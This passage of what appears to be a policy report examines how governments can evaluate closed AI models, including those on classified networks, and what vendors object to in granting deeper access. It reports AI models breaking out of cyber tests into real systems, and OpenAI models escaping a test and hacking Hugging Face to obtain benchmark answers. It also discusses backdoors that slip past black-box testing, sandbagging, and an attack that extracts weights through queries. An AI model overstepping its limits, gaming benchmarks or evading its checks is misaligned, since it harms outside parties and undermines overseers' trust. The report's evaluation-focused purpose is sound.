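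Proxy accounts, which don't reveal that a government is behind them, are the most direct protection against special treatment. They suit the monthly check for substituted models. They can't reach GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI has to approve the organisation and doesn't allow approved customers to pass their access on. The vendor can still see the questions, and using proxy accounts can mean it keeps the record for longer. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A government could ask the vendor to agree in advance to covert tests without saying which accounts it will use. The tests would then be permitted, but the vendor might still suspend an account partway through one.

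An office can also split a sensitive problem into unclassified questions and put the answers together itself. A model could help design a route, estimate fuel use and suggest repairs to a crane without learning which port is involved. This protects the government's knowledge only if the vendor doesn't connect the pieces, and monitoring across related requests is designed to connect them. The vendor can also still recognise the account and mark each piece. Splitting changes what the office measures, too. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, it would complete all five 59% of the time, provided the steps were independent and it couldn't correct earlier mistakes. A real agent might do better by noticing its errors or worse by losing track of the plan, and the office can't tell which from separate questions.

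DualChem suggests a milder version of the same idea, which is to ask about processes that have both legitimate and harmful uses. These questions reveal less to the vendor than questions about a specific weapon, because ordinary chemists ask them too. But the scores are also less direct evidence of how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

None of these measures can prove that a vendor hasn't trained on the questions, but an office can look for signs of it by holding some back. It could split DualChem's 600 questions at random, send 300 to the vendor now and keep the rest for a later version of the model. If that version had learned the answers to 60 of the exposed questions and could answer half of the others, it would score about 60% on the exposed set and 50% on the unseen set. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so the office would probably notice. A leak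 of 20 questions would usually go undetected. The comparison also works only once, because the vendor has then seen all 600.

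## Testing models hosted on classified government clouds

A model on a classified network runs on machines cut off from the internet, so an office testing it can name a damaged port or describe an unpublished flaw without sending that information to the vendor's public servers. The vendor may never learn that a test took place. But the office usually still has only API access to the model.

### From the vendor to the classified region

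The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 is for information classified up to secret, and systems that handle anything above that are usually called level 7. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run separate cloud regions for classified work, staffed by people with security clearances.

A vendor puts a model on a classified cloud by giving a cloud host or a defence contractor a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. Once the copy is in the separated region, the host loads it onto its processors and opens an API that only people on that network can reach. A contractor may then build its own application on top, as Palantir did with Anthropic's Claude in its Maven Smart System, and most users see only the application.

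Whoever administers the machines, normally the host's cleared staff in a classified region, can in principle copy the weights and read the prompts, because a processor needs both in readable form unless it uses a secure enclave. The vendor may have no way to reach the copy it handed over. Evaluators can read only their own prompts and the model's replies, so they may have no more access than a member of the public using a chatbot, even when the weights are in a government building. To go further, they would need the host to run their computations on the model, and the host would probably need the vendor's permission.

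Some cloud hosts also develop models. If an office tests Gemini in a classified region run by Google, cleared Google employees may administer the machines that process the tests. This would reduce the privacy the office wanted from testing there.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. Oracle joined them a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reports that the agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and focus on work such as combining data from many sources. The department described the permitted use as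 "lawful operational use", according to DW.

The list includes model suppliers and companies that mainly supply computers. It also includes Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI. If the department runs a model whose weights are public, its evaluators can examine it as closely as the licence allows. For the closed models on the list, the evaluators' rights depend on contracts that the public mostly can't read. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticised the department in July for releasing no meaningful information about the contractual limits on misuse.

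### What OpenAI can see and change

OpenAI is an exception because it published part of its contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a deal reached on 27 February for classified systems. Under the deal, the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own classifiers and other safeguards and keeps full discretion over them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

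OpenAI says this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody is using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. To do that, it must get some information about how the department uses the models, through its classifiers or cleared staff. An office testing a model under these terms should therefore assume that OpenAI may see signs of the tests, even if the prompts never leave the classified network. OpenAI can also update its classifiers, so refusal rates could change between rounds of testing even if the weights stay the same.

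OpenAI also says it will not give the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That rules out the helpful-only version an evaluator would want for capability tests. Civilian testers may be better placed than the military customer to run such tests. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, and its agreements support testing in classified environments, according to NIST.

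The contract extracts mention testing once, in a requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment, under an existing Pentagon directive. They don't specify what access the testers would get. The agreement excludes intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

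### What Anthropic can see and change

The best account of who controls the models comes from a lawsuit. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Once it is running, Anthropic can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts.

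A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic can't patch it as a software company would and has to train a new model to replace it. Before each replacement goes into use, the cloud host and the department run security tests and their own evaluations. They send prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise this testing, though it responds to the department's feedback.

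Claude Gov has one monitoring tool, which gives prompts a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in showing that it had no control. But the government also had reason to contradict him, and didn't. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, although an audit was under way. By August, Judge Rita Lin treated the point as undisputed.

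| | Claude Gov, from the court record | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's view of use | None | Enough for OpenAI to check its red lines |
| Classifiers | One monitor, which can't block and whose scores Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Changes after deployment | Only by replacing the model, after new tests by the host and the department | OpenAI can change the safeguards |
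| Vendor's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |

Claude Gov gives testers more privacy and a model that changes less. OpenAI's arrangement keeps the company's staff and safeguards involved, which may help when something goes wrong.

### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate it a supply chain risk.

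The department's reasons largely concerned access. A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box that might hide biases or backdoors. The first two concerns don't apply to a frozen model that the vendor can't reach. Michael repeated the warning about interference in a declaration on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had "poisoned".

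That last fear has a better technical basis than came out in the lawsuit. Judge Lin observed that the record contained no explanation of why the department's tests of each new model would be insufficient. The department tests models by sending prompts and examining the replies, and the work on sleeper agents showed that such tests can easily miss a backdoor. But this limitation applies to every closed model on the network. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the argument gave it no reason to single out Anthropic.

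It did give the department a reason to inspect the models' internals. The weights of each new Claude model were already on the department's side of the air gap, held by its host or contractor. With the right contract, the department could have scanned them for the crude kinds of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner detects, or compared the new model's activations with the old one's. Neither method would have ruled out a carefully designed backdoor, but both would have gone further than the tests Judge Lin described.

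On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had relied on a law that covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open stance on contract terms. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law, which also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. The judges found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the department had said it no longer used Anthropic's products.

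According to Judge Lin's order, the usage policy is purely contractual and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, while the appeals court's opinion says the company builds restrictions into the model. Both can be true, because the policy is a document and the trained refusals are in the weights. The department could have tested how far the refusals enforce the policy by writing a few hundred lawful tasks close to the disputed lines, running them on the classified copy and counting the refusals. This would have needed only the API it already had.

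### The nuclear agency's tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build one. Judging that requires people who know which answers are right, and that knowledge is classified, so even telling a vendor that an answer is correct can reveal a secret.

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency's staff could write candid questions and compare the answers with real weapons knowledge without sharing either with the company.

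After about a year, NNSA and Anthropic started to build a defence. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA wrote a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, and NNSA confirmed whether it had judged them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic therefore received the list and some verdicts on invented prompts, while NNSA kept its red-team questions and the reasons behind its judgements.

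The classifier was right 96% of the time in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That figure doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, and the false alarm rate matters a lot for a service with millions of users. Suppose 150 of the test prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them. By the rule from the earlier section on querying, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, or 20,000 flags per million harmless conversations. Anthropic has since run the classifier on real traffic, and its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggest the classifier works well, but doesn't give rates.

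The list presumably omits any indicator too sensitive to write down at the lower level, so the classifier may be weakest on the matters that worry NNSA most. The agency could check this by running it on classified questions inside the secure environment, and then tell Anthropic only the percentage the classifier missed.

The tests also depended on the contract. After Trump's order in February 2026, NNSA told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

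### What a classified network changes for a tester

If the vendor has no connection to the system, its retention terms for public APIs no longer matter. The office can use real test material, such as past logistics requests with the locations left in, which should also make the tests harder for the model to recognise. Questions that never leave the network can't end up in the vendor's next training run.

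A clean test record on a public service goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, and few public models stay unchanged for a year. With a frozen copy, the office can add up results over time. If it runs a long task 250 times a month without a failure, after a year it will have the 3,000 clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at 0.1%.

Even after the weights are frozen, the host may update its serving software or compress the weights to run on fewer processors, and a contractor may rewrite its application's system prompt. Any of these can change the model's answers, as Anthropic's own trouble with Claude Code showed. A frozen model will also do worse on questions about new equipment it never learned about, and an office tracking monthly scores could mistake that decline for tampering.

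A vendor with millions of customers can spot a new jailbreak in one account and block it in all of them, and customer complaints help it find faults in its servers. An isolated network has no vendor monitoring and gets neither benefit. Outsiders can't easily reach the model, but an employee can still misuse it, and a captured document can contain hidden instructions for an agent that reads it. Claude Gov's risk scores are useful only if someone in the government or at the host reads them and has the authority to act.

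Each new model has to pass the host's and the department's tests before anyone can use it, so classified networks tend to run older models than the public does. If the vendor finds a dangerous fault, it can fix its public service the same day, while the classified copy may keep the fault for weeks or months. An evaluator's report on the classified copy may be accurate but describe a model the vendor no longer recommends. Testers therefore need the vendor to tell them about faults it finds elsewhere, which it can do without seeing anything on the classified network.

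Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of the commercial Claude, which can detect and sometimes block requests in real time. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked on letting the agency use the model for its mission. A refusal rate measured on the public service would have been wrong for a government version, and a published CAISI result could be too high or too low for it.

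An office can check how far results from the public service carry over to the classified one by saving the public model's answers to a set of unclassified prompts and bringing them onto the classified network. There it can use the statistical test from Gao and colleagues to compare them with the local model's answers. If the two differ, it can run a benchmark on both models to measure how much the difference matters. With 400 questions and scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so only a gap of more than about 6 points would be distinguishable from chance. Comparing the two models question by question could detect smaller gaps.

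Test material can move up to a classified network much more easily than findings can move down, because someone has to review each result before it goes to the vendor or another agency. Evaluators must also move their tools up, including any second model that grades answers or writes attacks, and these tools have to share the cloud region's processors with the military's ordinary work.

### Deeper tests, and the terms they need

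The weights are already in the region, so none of the tests in earlier sections requires transferring them again. The obstacles are getting permission, staff and processors. The host could run the evaluators' code where the weights are stored and return only the results, which would give the office what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

| Assessment | What the host would do | What the contract would have to allow |
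|---|---|---|
| Precise scores on short answers, and better automated auditing | Turn on token probabilities and raw text completion | Use of those features |
| Capability without refusals | Run a copy with the classifiers off, or load a helpful-only version | Supply of that version for testing |
| Checks for sandbagging and for fragile safety training | Fine-tune a separate copy | Training on the government's examples, and rules for destroying the copy |
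| Probes, steering and backdoor scans | Run the evaluators' code on the model | Reading and changing activations |
| Comparison of an update with its predecessor | Keep both versions loaded | Continued use of the old version for a set period |
| Checking that the served model is the tested one | Record hashes of weights, prompts and serving software | Notice and a retest before any change |

The option in the first row is the cheapest and should raise few objections. OpenAI's published terms rule out the second for the Pentagon, though the department might persuade the company to make an exception for a small test system that no operational user can reach. Otherwise, the office would have to rely on CAISI's results from versions with fewer safeguards and check whether those results carry over.

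Fine-tuning would gain the most from a classified setting. An office can't upload secret worked examples to a vendor's public training service, but it can use them to fine-tune a copy of the model that stays in the classified region. That matters for sandbagging, because a short training run on the test task exposed Cedar in the UK AISI game. The retrained weights would have to be treated as classified, since a model can memorise its training text, and the vendor could then neither take the copy back nor inspect it. The contract therefore has to state who destroys the copy and who certifies its destruction.

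Tools that read a model's internals stay useful for longer when the model is frozen, because a probe trained on one version keeps working at least until that version is replaced.

These testing rights have to appear in more than one contract. When an agency buys Claude through a contractor's platform, the agency signs with the contractor, the contractor signs with the host or the vendor, and the vendor licenses its weights to the host. A clause in the agency's contract that lets evaluators read activations is useless if the vendor's licence forbids the host to run the evaluators' code. The federal government could solve this by requiring vendors to pass the same testing rights down the chain, much as contractors already have to pass security rules down to their suppliers.

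The contract should also keep the vendor's cleared staff out of the test system unless the evaluators invite them, and give the government the logs. It should let the office send sanitised findings to the vendor, as NNSA did, and require the vendor to respond. Hegseth's order gave the department up to six months to replace Claude, during which its staff could keep using a model from a company it had declared a risk. A department in that position would need to keep testing the old model until everyone had stopped using it, so its testing rights should last as long as the model stays on the network, even if its relationship with the vendor breaks down.

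## Vendors' objections on theft and trade secrets

Vendors have serious reasons to refuse a government these testing rights. A thief who copied the weights would get, for almost nothing, a model that the vendor spent large sums to train. Evaluators could pass design secrets to a rival or lose control of a model running without safeguards. Even a careful evaluation takes up the vendor's staff time and may delay a release.

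### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites figures that reportedly put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. They need only the architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. No classifier would screen their requests, and the tampering experiments described earlier suggest they could also train the model to stop refusing requests.

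A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A link carrying 1 gigabit per second would copy it in a little over two hours. RAND recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months, which leaves far more time to notice it.

A vendor can't disable a stolen copy of its weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaked after the developer had shared copies with outsiders. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak came from a guarded government site, but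 both support vendors' reluctance to share copies at all.

Each extra location also adds risk, and a vendor that gives one government a copy may find it hard to refuse others. If thieves had a 2% chance of taking the weights from any one site in a year, and break-ins were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites would be 18%. Attackers also look for the weakest site, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to stealing weights. One of its examples is a laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee, which held copies of records on 17.5 million people.

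How much a government's copy adds to the risk of theft depends on how its security compares with the vendor's. If the vendor's own sites have a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year and the government's site has a 1% chance, the total risk rises to just under 6%. If the government's site has a 10% chance, the total is 14.5%. RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) give a rough way to compare the vendor's and the government's security.

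| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An evaluator who can read the weights is effectively an insider, so a vendor could reasonably insist on at least security level 3 (SL3) at any site that holds a copy. Under RAND's definition of SL3, authorised people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.

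Vendors themselves are probably not far above that level. Companies don't publish their ratings, but in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. Work on SL5 is at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026.

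Vendors have also had lapses in controlling outsiders' access. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company announced its limited release. They reportedly used a contractor's access and guessed the model's online location. They were able to use the model, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the problem went beyond the contractor's systems.

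Governments have long guarded secrets at least as dangerous as model weights, including nuclear weapons designs, and classified networks already hold closed models. But they have also lost secrets. Hacking tools are the closest comparison to model weights, because they are files that work for whoever copies them. According to RAND, Chinese state hackers acquired and used an NSA tool called EpMe at least four years before its discovery. The theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the largest breach of US federal data, apparently began when attackers tricked staff into giving up their credentials.

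Isolating networks from the internet helps, but it isn't perfect. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on secret and top secret networks that test for contact with the internet. In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

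Model weights are probably still harder to steal from a well-run classified site than from commercial servers that have to stay online for customers. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states. The theft objection is much stronger when the weights would be copied to an ordinary office network, or when many governments each want a copy.

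### What a rival could learn

A rival with the weights can run the model, sell access to it or use its answers to train another one. The architecture shows how the vendor made the model powerful or cheap to run. Training details, such as the mix of data and the rewards used in reinforcement learning, show how to build the next model, and the weights reveal only some of them. Trade secret law protects this information only while it stays secret, so a single leak can destroy its value.

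RAND considers architecture harder to secure than weights because an engineer can memorize it. Some of it can also be learned through an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to work out the width of several OpenAI models and copy the entire last layer of two of them.

Their method depends on the last step of the model's calculation:

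z = W · h

Here h is the list of activation values at the end of the network, W is a large table of weights, and z holds the logit for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens while h has only 2,048 values, so every z is a combination of the 2,048 columns of W. An attacker who collects the lists of logits from a few thousand random prompts will find that they are all combinations of just 2,048 of them, and that number is the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from these lists, up to a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

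Commercial APIs don't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues rebuilt the full set of logits by using the bias to push different tokens into the top few. They used these logits to copy the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that copying its last layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

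Richer API access does leak secrets, and the token probabilities involved are among the most useful things an evaluator can ask for. But the leak exposed only the last layer, which in the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. Earlier methods for stealing whole networks don't work on models of this size and kind, and nobody knows whether better ones will. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about extracting weights through queries, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

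Any paying customer could have run this attack, so keeping government evaluators out wouldn't have prevented it. Deeper access does reveal more, since an evaluator who can read activations can find the model's width immediately by counting the values in the hidden-state vector h.

### Evaluators who work for several vendors

In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The report, which The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, gave no example of an evaluator who had done this. The remedies under discussion included having the vendor's employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

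Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies can pass on know-how without meaning to. An engineer who has seen one vendor's solution to a training problem may ask the next vendor why it doesn't do the same. This is especially difficult for government testers, because CAISI and UK AISI are useful partly because they compare rival vendors' models. A ban on working with two vendors at once would require a separate team for each, which few agencies could staff.

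Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Details of how a vendor rewarded its model during training are commercially valuable, and they may explain why the model cheats on tests. Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, but model architecture stays off limits, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried on 15 October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings, and METR can publicly question those redactions. An arrangement like this can work for questions about behaviour and company practice, but it would not suit a backdoor scan, which needs some knowledge of the model's architecture.

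US law gives vendors some protection when the evaluator is a federal agency. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, with penalties that include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company may be owed compensation if the government discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. These laws protect vendors fairly well against careless officials. They do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, and it is hard to prove that a former evaluator used something they remembered.

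### Accidents during outside tests

A vendor can object that testing a model without its safeguards gives the most dangerous configuration to people whose test environments the vendor doesn't control, and that the vendor will get the blame if something goes wrong.

Several such accidents happened in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during cyber tests. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The tests should have run in isolation, but a mistake in a third party's test environment had left the models with internet access. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live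 internet in one of its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A fourth case of Claude reaching outside systems came to light in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

These cases show that outside evaluators, including a capable government institute, can lose control of a model, but they don't show that vendors control models better. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the benchmark they were working on, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies faults in the models as well as in the test environments, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow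 task.

None of these explanations depends on who held the weights. The danger came from giving a capable model tools, a goal and a route to the internet with its safeguards off, which an evaluator can do through queries alone. Reading the activations of a model that has no tools is much less risky.

Anthropic began reviewing its cyber test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It halted outside cyber evaluations of its models at about that time and later lifted the halt. The halt was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that Anthropic alone decided when outside testing could continue. A government that relied on Anthropic for versions without safeguards would have had only the commercial product when it had most reason to examine the models closely.

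Vendors have also withdrawn access for commercial reasons. Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic chose to make that exception, and a government would be less exposed to such choices if it had its own copy of the model or a contract that guaranteed testing for a fixed period.

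### Staff time and release dates

Deep access also creates work for the vendor. Its engineers must build interfaces for reading activations, set up accounts and logs, and explain an unfamiliar system to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people with experience of these safeguards, and that they may be busy. Evaluations also tend to take longer than planned. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. This was partly because a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Better preparation by OpenAI might have saved time for both sides.

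Delaying a model's release can cost a vendor much more than the staff time needed to support an evaluation. If three engineers support an evaluation for the 20 business days that the EU code suggests, at $2,000 per person per day, their time costs $120,000. If the vendor expects the new model to bring in an extra $500 million a month, waiting four weeks for the results could cost it thousands of times as much. A rival that skipped the evaluation could also take some of the vendor's customers permanently.

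The figure is an upper limit, because some customers would buy later and evaluators can start on an earlier version while training continues. The cost also arises only if the release has to wait for the results. A military office that tests a model already on sale delays only its own use of the model. Shared rules for evaluations would reduce the time spent negotiating, and a single contact person at the vendor would reduce interruptions, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

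Addressing vendors' objections about theft can strengthen their objections about staff time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to prevent theft by states would slow safety research a lot. Evaluators working under the same restrictions would also need more time, as would the vendor staff who support them.

### Which objections depend on custody

| Objection | Government holds a copy | Vendor keeps the weights but allows deep access |
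|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Adds a site that the vendor can't watch | Adds no copy, but a badly built interface could let one out |
| Loss of design secrets | Evaluators can work out most of the architecture | Activations reveal the width; the vendor can withhold much of the rest |
| Know-how reaching rivals | Applies to anyone who studies the model closely | Applies, most of all to embedded evaluators, who also see how the company works |
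| Accidents | The vendor can't shut down a test that goes wrong | The vendor can cut access, if it notices in time |
| Staff time | Mostly before the test, for installation and documentation | Throughout the test |
| Release delay | Only if the release waits for results | Only if the release waits for results |

Theft is the strongest objection to giving evaluators custody of the weights, and keeping the weights on the vendor's machines removes most of it. The concern about accidents applies equally to the black-box tests that vendors already allow on models without safeguards. A vendor that allows those tests but refuses to return activations therefore needs another reason, most plausibly protecting its design secrets.

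## Deeper access while the vendor keeps the weights

A vendor can keep its weights and still let outside evaluators run computations on them. Evaluators can send experiments to the vendor's machines or have their staff work in the vendor's offices. Both sides can also put their confidential data into hardware that neither can read.

### Sending experiments to the weights

Unlike an ordinary API, a remote white-box interface also accepts instructions about the model's internals. Suppose CAISI wants a probe that detects when a closed model has recognised that it is being tested. It uploads 2,000 short labelled texts, names a layer, and asks for the activations at the last token of each text. The vendor's servers run the texts through the model and send back those activations. If the layer has 8,192 values per token at 16 bits each, the download is about 33 megabytes. CAISI trains the probe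 on its own computers and uploads it, and the vendor's servers apply it to new conversations.

This is a form of "structured access", meaning access through an interface that allows more than a commercial API but still guards against misuse. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals for it by Shevlane (2022) and by Bucknall and Trager (2023). Researchers already work this way on open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service run from Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on its servers. Users write experiments with the Python library NNsight, which sends the servers the steps that read or change activations and returns the values the user asked to save.

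The service saves its users the cost of hardware, but it does not have to keep any weights secret. No vendor is publicly known to offer an equivalent for a closed frontier model, although the fine-tuning services described earlier provide a small part of the same access. A full interface could support most of the assessments in the earlier sections.

| Assessment | What the evaluator sends | What the vendor's machines do | What comes back |
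|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | A few worked examples and the test tasks | Fine-tune a separate copy and run the tasks at several points | Scores and transcripts |
| Strength of safety training | Harmful examples and many combinations of settings | Train a copy with each combination | Replies to harmful requests, and general ability scores |
| Evaluation awareness | Test scenarios, directions and strengths for steering | Change the activations while the model runs | The steered model's replies |
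| Backdoors | The scanner's code | Read output probabilities and attention patterns | Suspected triggers |
| Substitution of the served model | Prompts and answers saved from the public service | Calculate how likely the tested model was to write each answer | Probabilities |

A badly designed interface could leak the weights. Much of a language model consists of linear steps, in which a table of weights W turns one list of values x into another, y = W·x. If the interface returns both x and y, and each list has 8,192 values, an evaluator can solve for W from 8,192 suitable pairs. Those pairs take up about 270 megabytes and reveal all 67 million weights in W.

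The limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends would help here too. At 100 megabytes a day, extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 27 years by any method. The probe experiment fits easily under such a limit. Training a sparse autoencoder on the evaluator's own machines does not fit, because it takes terabytes of activations. The vendor's machines would have to do the training and return only the results.

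The vendor also has to choose between a fixed menu of operations and a sealed environment that runs whatever code the evaluator writes. A menu is safer and easier to support, but it leaves out any method the vendor didn't think of. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for sensitive kinds of access. It also extends its argument about steering to every other kind of access, proposing that outside evaluators get the equivalent of whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. That rule seems workable because the vendor must already have built the tools for its own staff, though making them safe for outsiders is extra work.

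The vendor still sees everything the evaluator uploads, and the evaluator has to trust that the activations come from the right model. These limits matter little for a sandbagging check on ordinary coding tasks, but a great deal if the test questions are secret.

### Running a test that neither side can read

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the vendor and the weights from the evaluator. Both sides first agree on a program that loads the weights, puts the questions to the model, grades the replies and releases a result. The vendor and the evaluator each encrypt their own files and send them to the machine that will run the program. Once the program is loaded, each side checks the enclave's attestation before releasing the key to its files. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test, releases the result and erases everything else.

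A single score on 600 questions can take only 601 values, so it carries less than 10 bits of information, too little to leak a useful part of the weights. But an evaluator who gets only the score can't check whether the model cheated. The program could instead encrypt the full transcripts so that only the evaluator can read them, which would reveal no more about the weights than ordinary API replies do.

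White-box tests are harder to fit into this design. A vendor will want to read any code that accesses its model's activations, and that code may reveal what the government is looking for. As a compromise, the vendor could approve a general program for running probes, and the evaluator could supply the probe itself as encrypted data. The program can limit its output to one number per conversation.

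Trask and colleagues tested the enclave approach in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Citing that work, Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time. This is a nuisance for a short benchmark and worse for a week of long agent runs between offices in London and San Francisco. If the machine restarts halfway through, both sides would probably have to check it and release their keys again.

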